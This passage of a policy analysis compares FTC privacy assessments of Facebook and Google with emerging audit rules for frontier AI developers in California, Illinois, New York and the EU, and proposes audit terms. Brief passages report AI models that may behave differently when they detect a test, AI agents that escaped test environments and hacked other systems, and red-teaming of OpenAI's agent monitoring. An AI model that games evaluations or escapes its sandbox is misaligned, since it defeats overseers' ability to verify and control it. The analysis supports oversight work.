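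Keeping assessments secret hides what they found as well as what was fixed. A 2013 news report quoted by the IAPP said the first audit of Facebook had found that its privacy program "met or exceeded" the order's requirements. That assessment also contained PwC's warning about device makers, which attracted wide attention only in 2018, after a New York Times article. The IAPP summarized the article as saying that the problem was "uncovered and dismissed" during the assessment. A count of clean reports in 2013 would have included this one, and some of the other redacted reports may contain similar warnings.

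There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because misuse of data often stays hidden and some clean reports may have missed violations that nobody has found. Since the numbers of unnoticed successes and undiscovered failures are unknown, the table can't be used to calculate how often assessments work.

It does support a narrower criticism of PwC, which gave three clean opinions after the problems were public. Unpublicized successes elsewhere don't excuse that. The uniformity of the older reports is also suspicious, and Meta made the best argument for why. Defending itself against Protiviti's long list of gaps, Meta argued that a report with no gaps should raise concerns about the company's program or the depth of the review. It relied partly on Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen's compliance. By that standard, PwC's 2015 and 2017 reports on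 Meta should have worried the FTC.

A better estimate would require re-examining a sample of assessments, including ones that never led to a scandal. The FTC has done this for its merger orders. Gray describes a 2017 study that reviewed 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, including 50 as case studies, and collected information from nearly 200 businesses. She knew of no similar study of the privacy assessments. The FTC's inspector general reviewed the consumer protection bureau in 2015 and reported no problems with its oversight of privacy orders, but that review covered how the bureau used its resources and met its goals, and did not retest any assessor's work.

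Financial auditing has a regulator that inspects auditors' work, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Gray recounts that in November 2011 the board published findings of serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits it had inspected, including excessive reliance on what management said. These findings are a useful warning about PwC, which also assessed Google, Facebook and Twitter. But they don't give an error rate for privacy work, because the tasks differ and the board tends to pick riskier audits for inspection.

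### The reports that found fault

PwC's 2013 warning is the best evidence that even the old, company-written assessments could work. PwC found the weakness within months of the order taking effect, five years before the press reported on it. As in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook was relying on outsiders' promises without checking them. If Facebook had responded by checking its partners properly, the assessment would have been a clear success.

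Protiviti's report had a larger effect. According to the FTC (2023), its action that year was its third against Facebook over privacy. It was the first to rest mainly on an assessor's findings. By Meta's count, the FTC devoted 1,066 paragraphs of its preliminary findings to the privacy program and less than a tenth of its findings to the coding errors. In the earlier cases, the government had a clean assessment on file and based its complaints on other evidence.

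Meta disputes how serious the gaps were. It says that most of them concerned processes it had adopted voluntarily, and that Protiviti applied broader criteria than the order's, drawing on outside standards and its own experience. A gap that Protiviti identified was therefore not necessarily a violation. Meta also says that only a fraction of its safeguards had gaps, but the figures are redacted in the public version of its filing. Still, a report with findings whose seriousness is disputed is much more useful to a regulator than one with no findings.

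PwC's unfinished 2019 report deserves less weight as evidence of detection, because PwC wrote it when the FTC was already investigating.

### Privacy staff or paperwork

Assessments might also do good without catching violations, by forcing companies to hire privacy staff and build routines. Two groups of scholars disagree about how much this happens.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, take the optimistic view. For their 2011 article *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and they later extended the research to four European countries in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). The American officers said that FTC enforcement and state data breach laws had made privacy a strategic concern at their companies. The FTC's vague standard helped, because companies could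 not satisfy it with a fixed checklist and needed an expert with real influence to anticipate what consumers and regulators would object to.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, reached a darker conclusion after interviewing a different group, the engineers and other technologists who designed products. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that privacy played little part in their work. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that policies, training, assessments and similar measures often become symbols that stand in for protection. He borrowed this idea from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had studied how employers responded to anti-discrimination law and how judges came to accept the employers' procedures as evidence of compliance. Commissioner Ohlhausen's reliance on LifeLock's certificates resembles what Edelman described.

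The two sets of interviews conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A chief privacy officer can have a large staff and the chief executive's attention while an engineer at the same company hardly notices. Both methods also have weaknesses. Privacy officers have reason to think their work matters, and leading officers are probably not typical. Engineers may not recognize a rule as a privacy measure once it is part of the software they use every day.

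Facebook before 2019 fits Waldman's account well. It had 61 privacy controls and regularly received clean opinions but, according to the government, generally did not screen developers. Google's count of events during its privacy week is a smaller example. The IAPP's 2018 commentary, written for the privacy profession, acknowledged "growing evidence" that the orders produced box-checking, but also credited the FTC with shaping the profession.

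The best support for Bamberger and Mulligan in these cases comes from later events. Meta says it spent billions of dollars on its new program and has thousands of professionals working on it full-time. Spending alone doesn't protect privacy, but the company did find and report its own coding errors in 2019 and 2020. Those discoveries are only modest evidence that the orders worked, since Facebook was negotiating a settlement when it disclosed the first errors and was under intense scrutiny throughout. According to EY, Google's engineers also audited code for privacy problems, which is closer to the influence on design that Waldman found missing.

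Neither position tells us much about the outside assessments. Bamberger and Mulligan published their American interviews before Google came under the first order for a comprehensive privacy program, so the officers were describing the effect of FTC enforcement in general. Waldman's engineers could say whether privacy affected their work, but not whether it would have affected it even less without an assessor. Isolating the effect of the assessments would require comparing similar companies with and without them, but the FTC imposes them only on companies it has already accused of wrongdoing.

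## Audits of frontier AI developers: present rules, practice and proposals

At the end of 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let an outsider check its safety practices. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028. California has set up a system for approving AI auditors, but companies do not have to hire them. The European Union has a code of practice that companies may sign, and the European Commission can also examine models itself. Under most of these rules, the developer chooses its own reviewer and writes much of the standard it is reviewed against, as Google and Facebook did under the FTC's early orders.

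### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Reports on new models must also disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

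The developer also sets the standard. According to a California Assembly legislative analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could lawfully announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. Few companies would want to publish that, so the more practical problem is that a company can publish a good framework and then ignore it. Akerman, another law firm, sees no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking whether developers follow their own frameworks.

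Both states had considered an audit requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law with an earlier bill that required annual audits by independent assessors. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, but his stated objection was that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering where people used the model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, a California working group on AI policy later recommended third-party audits. The legislature still left them out of SB 53.

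New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required a yearly independent audit too. Lawmakers dropped it when they amended the act to resemble California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical, but New York has a new oversight office that can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. If the office tried to restore the audit by rule, developers could point out that the legislature had removed it.

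### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

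The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The payment cannot depend on the audit's results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest forms of pressure, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, as plants in Gujarat could. The audit provisions also give state officials no power to reject an auditor or approve the scope of its work, whereas in 2012 the FTC could at least reject Facebook's choice of assessor.

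The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, protection of unreleased models and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that followed a weak framework. The FTC assessments had a similar problem, because management wrote the criteria. One improvement is that frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them and complain about a weak one, whereas Google's seven points became known only through a records request.

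The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This is worrying because similar wording in Facebook's 2012 FTC order left room for attestation. Accountants wrote their generally accepted auditing standards for financial statements, and frontier AI safety has no equally settled set. The act does require more than an opinion on management's statement, because the auditor must assess internal controls in detail and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also disclose its method and the kind of information it reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report, whereas no individual signed PwC's 2017 report on Facebook.

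Outsiders will see far more of these audits than they did of the FTC assessments. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary, and must describe and justify any redactions as far as it safely can. But the state receives the same redacted version. Even when the attorney general asks for the report, the developer may black out trade secrets and security-related material. Illinois officials may therefore have to decide whether to sue without having read the whole report, whereas the FTC received full reports, though it often made poor use of them. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through investigations.

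The penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, while Facebook's 2019 penalty was about 9% of its revenue. The act also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition could make the audits more useful than one would expect from the fines. Most of the FTC's cases depended on false statements, and an auditor's report could supply the evidence that a developer's statement was false.

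Illinois can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, which partly addresses the funding problem that hampered the FTC. The engrossed version of the bill also let developers comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law required equivalent independent audits.

### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

In September 2026, California followed up with two laws about auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria and a procedure for suspending organizations, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

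Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an assessor, and a company that does may pay at market rates. Assessors that apply to the state must describe the metrics and methods they propose to use, so the method need not come from the developer, but the state will not set a minimum standard. BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed August amendments that removed the proposed minimum standards and the commission meant to oversee them. It still opposed the bill, arguing that a California-specific system was premature, while OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

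In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, SB 813 treats an audit under a standard identified through the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The FTC's majority took roughly the same view of LifeLock's card-security certificates. The bill's rule gives companies some reason to buy an audit voluntarily, and also some reason to look for a lenient one.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered firms may not conduct audits of compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators loosened the bill's independence rules. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version instead bars job negotiations during the audit and, more generally, relationships likely to impair independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain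 conditions are exempt from some of the registry's rules, including some on independence. This exemption relies heavily on the accounting profession's own rules, under which PwC cleared Facebook three times.

In November, California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so its approach may become less voluntary. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

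### The European Union's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act itself does not require them to hire an outside reviewer. Companies can sign the July 2025 code of practice to show compliance, though Meta declined to. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The company chooses the evaluator and writes its own safety framework within the code's requirements.

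Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under Article 92 of the act, it may appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. None of the American laws on AI auditing gives a regulator a comparable right to choose the examiner.

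| Rules | Outside check required? | Who picks the reviewer | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it wants one | The developer |
| Illinois act | Every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, on ten topics in the act |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | Mainly the verification organization |
| EU code of practice | Usually, for signatories | The developer | The developer, within the code |
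| Commission evaluation | When the Commission decides | The Commission | The AI Act |
| Facebook's 2012 order | Every two years | Facebook, unless the FTC objected | Facebook |
| Facebook's 2020 order | Every two years | Facebook, with FTC approval | The order, in ten requirements |

On both questions, the Illinois audit is closer to Facebook's 2012 order than to its replacement.

### What developers allow voluntarily

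For now, most outside scrutiny depends on developers' consent. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, test some models before release. They mostly examine what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and how well its safeguards hold. Checking whether the company kept its promises is a separate task, and a developer could pass one and fail the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, published a report on third-party assessments in 2025, but its guidance doesn't require anyone to commission one.

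According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most assessments use only public information and products that anyone can access. Developers that give assessors more access do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Gray made the same complaint about the contracts between companies and their privacy assessors.

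Researchers with deep access can produce a critical report even without a legal mandate. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers with such access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Current American law would not require a less confident company to allow the same test.

### The most detailed proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and 47 coauthors, describes a fuller system. Some coauthors work at organizations that already assess AI companies or could sell such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but some of their employers would benefit if audits became common.

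The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. The company writes only the first of these standards, so weak policies would not guarantee it a clean report. Auditors could also set their own metrics and criteria, and widen the audit's scope when a problem emerged.

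Brundage and his coauthors want auditors to examine the whole organization, because testing one model can miss dangers elsewhere. A company may use a powerful model internally without releasing it, or fail to protect it from theft. Its managers may ignore its own safety staff. PwC examined organizations but paid too little attention to what happened to users' data, whereas an auditor who tests only a model overlooks problems in the organization.

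Audits would come with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in the conclusions:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, reduces reliance on the company's statements and takes in risks across the company. The proposal treats it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
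- AAL-3 would go further, with auditors taking less for granted across the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.
- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The levels would have made the assessments the FTC required easier to interpret. A label closer to AAL-1 would have shown readers how much PwC's "reasonable assurance" depended on Facebook's own account. Only at AAL-4 would auditors claim to have ruled out the kind of concealment that the government alleged at Facebook.

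Auditors would get access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff. The more assurance an audit is supposed to give, the more access they would get. To protect secrets, a few members of the team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarize it for the auditors. If that system comes from the company under audit, the auditors have to trust a product they are supposed to examine.

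The independence rules include disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry in either direction. The proposal is more tentative on payment. It recommends "urgently" exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not require any of them before audits begin. This is understandable because no central fund exists, but companies would probably pay their own auditors in the first audits, as they did under the arrangement that Gujarat's trial replaced.

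Brundage and his coauthors want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for checks on the quality of audits and publish the results. The privacy assessments had nothing comparable. California's power to suspend verification organizations is a step toward such supervision, although SB 813 does not require the state to repeat any of the organizations' work.

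The proposal is weaker than Facebook's 2020 order on regulators' access to reports. Boards and executives would receive the unredacted report, but regulators would receive it only "in some cases". Under the order, the FTC automatically gets every assessment of Meta, and it could not have built its 2023 case without Protiviti's full report.

### Amodei's plan and the leaked bill

Two proposals for federal law came from Anthropic in the fall of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training.

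Evaluators who work inside a company could hear of problems missing from its formal records, as the Cambridge Analytica transfer may have been at Facebook. But they might also come to see matters as their hosts do. In the factory study, audit teams with a returning member recorded 4% fewer violations. It would help if someone other than the lab employed the evaluators and rotated them. Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Amodei does have an interest in how Congress regulates his company, but evaluators with real access would also burden the company.

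The month before, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a license. There is a case for this while so few people can do the work, since slow licensing could keep out some of the best. But a regulator that can revoke licenses can remove careless evaluators, whereas the FTC had to wait until an assessor came up for approval again.

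The leaked bill also let the government block a model only if it could show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. An auditor who found weak safeguards could rarely prove that. Protiviti's long list of gaps, for example, showed that Facebook's program needed work but not that any particular harm was about to occur. The bill would have overridden some state laws as well. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording could determine whether the Illinois audits take place.

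### Where the comparison with privacy assessments fails

The FTC imposes privacy assessments on companies it has already accused of wrongdoing, so PwC could know from the start that apps were a risk at Facebook. The AI laws apply to companies because of their size, so a first audit may have no known failure to start from. But legislators can impose the same terms on every large developer at once, which would let readers compare several companies' reports for the same year. The FTC, by contrast, negotiated its orders one at a time and published little of the resulting assessments.

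An AI model is also easier to test than a privacy program, because a second team can put the same questions to the same model and compare the answers, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated pollution readings. Illinois makes little use of this advantage. Its act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model.

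Rechecks of AI audits have a weakness that those in Gujarat did not, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it suspected a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly emitted less pollution when their software detected laboratory conditions, but engineers had programmed them to do so, whereas an AI model's test results may mislead its developer too. Two teams that ran the same recognizable test could then get matching results that were both wrong, and an auditor paid for matching the recheck, as in Gujarat, would earn the full bonus. Auditors would also need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary use.

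The FTC's two-year reporting periods suited programs that changed slowly, but frontier developers release new models months apart. A company that releases a model every four months would release three during one Illinois audit year, and people might have stopped using the first before the report appeared. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change, and that a major release or serious incident trigger a new review. Periodic audits would cover slower-moving matters such as governance. Regulators would also have to act faster, since a delay like the FTC's 22 months over Protiviti's report would span several generations of models.

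Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers. The FTC could require three years' experience in privacy because many firms had it. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, which a large accounting firm could satisfy by bringing in a few specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* also favors subcontracting and consortia, which seems sensible as long as the experts help reach the conclusions. Auditors of frontier developers also have only a handful of possible clients, so a firm that offends one could lose a large share of its business. Losing Facebook as a client would have had little effect on PwC.

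The greatest difference between the privacy cases and frontier AI is the possible harm. Most of the privacy violations lasted for months or years, and the FTC could still stop them and impose penalties when it discovered them late. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A fine afterward would repair very little of that harm. A year without an incident would not prove that the safeguards worked, just as LifeLock's lack of a known breach did not prove that its security was sound.

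Outsiders are also less likely to catch what an auditor misses. Jonathan Mayer could examine Google's cookies because the code ran in his own browser, but he could not have tested a model that a company used only internally. Such a model can still do damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026). The Transparency Coalition says news that OpenAI's technology had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alerted the public to the need for safeguards. An audit timed to a product's release would come too late to prevent an accident during testing. Illinois does require developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

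## Terms for an audit of frontier AI safety practices

The Illinois act lets a developer choose its own auditor and write much of what the auditor checks. A legislature that wanted a stricter audit would have to settle both matters itself and decide what happens after a bad report. The privacy cases offer evidence on most of these choices, but usually only one or two examples for each, and only the choice of who selects the auditor has been tested in a randomized trial.

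### Choosing, paying and dismissing the auditor

The best-supported term is that the developer should neither choose its auditor nor control the fee. The Gujarat trial strongly supports this, but only as part of a package that included rechecks. Nobody has tried that package on a question as open as whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternative payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But according to the paper, insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. A levy looks simpler. Illinois can already divide its administrative costs pro rata among large developers, as Levi and colleagues explain, and a legislature could add auditors'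 fees to that charge.

The cost of an audit would be modest for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The proposal's very rough estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, its lowest assurance level, and $1 million or more at AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. In January 2026 the proposal estimated that probably a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm with no other business would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%, which is hard in a market with a handful of developers. Central payment would ease this problem, because no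 developer could move its fees to another auditor.

Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since finishing their work on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. A long ban on moving between developers and auditors would exclude many of the people who know the subject. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks in an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs.

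Random assignment might give a firm that specializes in biology an audit that is mainly about cybersecurity. The regulator could choose only the lead auditor at random and let that firm hire specialists.

Someone must also be able to remove a careless auditor before the next audit cycle. The FTC had no express power to do this at Facebook, though it did in the Herbalife order. The testimony about FTC pressure on Twitter's assessor is a reason for caution, because an auditor whom the regulator can dismiss at will has even more reason to do what it hints it wants. That evidence is one witness's impression, but it is enough to justify a simple precaution. The regulator could be required to give written reasons for a dismissal, which the auditor could contest in court.

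Gray suggests that the FTC write to a company or its assessor in advance with specific concerns and expectations. This is a good way to direct an audit if the auditor attaches every such letter to its report, so that readers can see whether the regulator asked for particular tests or for particular conclusions.

### Criteria from more than one source

Google's seven points clearly show what can happen when a company writes its own criteria. The evidence that outside criteria produce better reports is weaker. Protiviti was much more critical of Facebook than PwC had been, but FTI apparently reported no material noncompliance at X under terms nearly identical to Protiviti's.

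A legislature can't copy an existing standard into law because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges, nobody has yet produced generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Detailed tests written into a statute could be out of date within months, and developers might learn to pass them without becoming safer. California's SB 813 provides for working groups that will gather opinions on safety standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Working groups are more flexible than tests fixed in a statute, but the companies with the most at stake will probably send the most people to them.

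It would be better for the law to set the questions and for the auditor to choose the tests. One question might be whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined user from getting help with a biological weapon. The auditor would write down its tests and its standard for passing before seeing any results, so that neither it nor the developer could change the standard afterward.

The audit criteria should still include the developer's own framework, because it is easier to prove that a developer broke a promise than that its program was unreasonable. But the auditor should also have to report serious risks that the framework omits, much as the 2020 order required Facebook's assessor to look for gaps.

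Facebook's treatment of device makers supports one narrower term, which is that an auditor should have to report when a company substitutes one control for another and say whether the new one is weaker. PwC's warning disappeared after Facebook substituted an easier control. This is only one case, but it is well documented, and the extra work is small.

### Scope and internal use

The Upromise case supports naming what the auditor must examine. The order specified a type of product, so anyone could see that the assessment had skipped it. An AI law could likewise specify that the audit must cover every frontier model the developer trains, including those it never sells.

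The wording of the Illinois General Assembly's act leaves room for gaps in an audit. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a promise about deployment need not cover a model that only the developer's staff use. The framework must separately describe how the developer reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but the act does not define "extensively". The audit clause also covers only its own section of the act. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in the next section, so an auditor who found an unreported incident would apparently not have to mention it.

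None of the privacy cases involved a product that was dangerous before its release. The argument for auditing internal use therefore rests on recent AI incidents, such as agents escaping from test environments. These incidents are good evidence of a hazard but provide little evidence about whether an auditor would have prevented it.

Developers will object that unreleased models are among their most valuable secrets. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and often use "clean teams", small groups who may read the other side's confidential material but take no part in decisions that could exploit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends using clean teams in AI audits. It also notes that information could pass between rivals who share an auditor, a risk that would be hard to avoid while there are so few auditors.

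### Evidence beyond the developer's word

Several cases support a rule that auditors may not base any conclusion mainly on what managers say. PwC accepted that app developers had agreed to Facebook's rules, and LifeLock's card-security auditor was apparently willing to accept plans for repairs instead of completed repairs.

The new state laws only partly require auditors to look for stronger evidence. According to Xinhua, California's two auditing laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could arguably satisfy that definition without testing a model.

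The Illinois act lets the developer stop auditors from copying, keeping or removing the materials they review. This protects secrets, but it could leave a second firm with nothing to recheck. Gray points to an alternative in a 2014 FTC case against Consumer Portfolio Services, an auto lender, whose agreement with its outside monitor had to give FTC staff access to the monitor's employees and working papers. An AI auditor could leave its papers at the developer's offices in a locked archive that only the regulator and the second firm could open.

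An auditor also needs a way to respond when a developer refuses access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the auditor draw an adverse inference if the developer has no good reason for refusing. Otherwise, the developer would do best to refuse access where its practices were weakest.

### Checking one promise

Suppose a developer promises not to deploy any model above a stated capability threshold until a named executive has approved the model's safeguards. Illinois frameworks will have to describe roughly this kind of review. To test the promise, the auditor needs a list of deployments. Each new model counts as a deployment, and a major update, a release to a new group of users or the start of extensive internal use might also count.

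For each deployment, the auditor compares the time the executive signed with the time the developer's servers first ran that version for its users. The deployment fails if the executive signed after that first run. The auditor should take both times from system logs, since anyone can backdate a form.

If a fraction $p$ of the records fail and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence of seeing at least one, that chance must be no more than 5%:

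$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If 5% of the records fail, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 records. If 1% fail, it gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. A clean sample of 59 therefore makes a failure rate of 5% or more unlikely, but it doesn't establish that every deployment had a sign-off, so it offers little assurance if one failure could be catastrophic.

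The formula also assumes a long list. If a developer made only twenty deployments in a year and one lacked a sign-off, the auditor would have to check nineteen to have a 95% chance of finding it. The auditor might as well check all twenty, and a mandate should require a check of every item whenever the list is short.

### When the list is incomplete

An auditor who checks every record on a list can still miss failures that the developer left off it. Suppose a developer made 100 deployments, five of them without a sign-off, and gave the auditor a list of the other 95. The failure rate on the list is zero, so the probability of finding no failures is $(1-0)^n = 1$ for a sample of any size $n$.

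This can happen even when the developer is honest. A team that skips the sign-off may also skip the form that puts a deployment on the list. Facebook's poor incident records may have hidden the Cambridge Analytica transfer from PwC in the same way.

The auditor therefore has to start from a record that the safety team doesn't write. Computing logs show which models ran on which machines, and when. The auditor can pick deployments from the logs and look for the matching sign-offs. If the logs contain all 100 deployments in the example, a random sample of 59 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of the five failures. A sample of 45 would be enough for a 95% chance, because the set is small.

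*Frontier AI Auditing* calls the systematic tracking of computing power "compute accounting" and warns that it is technically difficult. At the lower assurance levels, auditors will probably have to take claims about computing on trust. At AAL-3, which is not yet feasible, they could expect to detect undisclosed major training runs. A rougher check should be possible sooner. The auditor could get bills directly from cloud providers, add up the jobs in the developer's logs and ask the developer to explain any large difference between the two. This wouldn't catch a small internal deployment, which may use too little computing to stand out.

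Two other gaps would remain. First, a developer could classify a model as just below the threshold, and the model would then need no sign-off. The auditor should therefore repeat the capability tests on some of the models nearest the threshold. Second, a signature shows only that someone approved the safeguards. To learn whether they work, the auditor has to attack them and confirm that the model it tests is the one in use. AAL-2 includes that confirmation.

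### Frequency and triggers

Suppose a violation starts at a random moment in a reporting period and continues until the auditor reports it. If the period lasts $T$ months and the report takes another $L$ months, the violation lasts $T/2 + L$ months on average and $T + L$ months at most.

| Reporting period | Time to write the report | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2 months | 14 months | 26 months |
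| One year | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The first row matches the later assessments under Facebook's 2012 order. The second is a favorable reading of the Illinois act, which sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and gives the developer another 30 days to publish. All the figures assume that the auditor catches the violation the first time, but Twitter used security details for advertising for more than six years, during which it received three clean reports.

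Frontier developers release models much more often than the two-year schedule produces reports. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and skips the sign-off for one of them. Under the two-year schedule, it would release three more models, on average, before a report revealed the lapse. Under the quarterly schedule, the report would come before the next release, but customers would already have been using the model for more than ten weeks on average.

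Auditing everything every quarter is unrealistic. An AAL-2 audit takes several months, too long to fit in a quarter, and four a year would cost each developer at least $4 million. An auditor could instead adapt the mixed schedule in *Frontier AI Auditing* by examining governance once a year, comparing sign-offs with computing logs every quarter, and adding a review after a new model above the threshold, a serious incident or a weakened safeguard.

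The auditor will miss incidents unless the developer has to report them. Facebook's 2020 order required the company to tell its assessor about certain misuse of data. Illinois requires developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a legislature could easily require them to send the auditor a copy.

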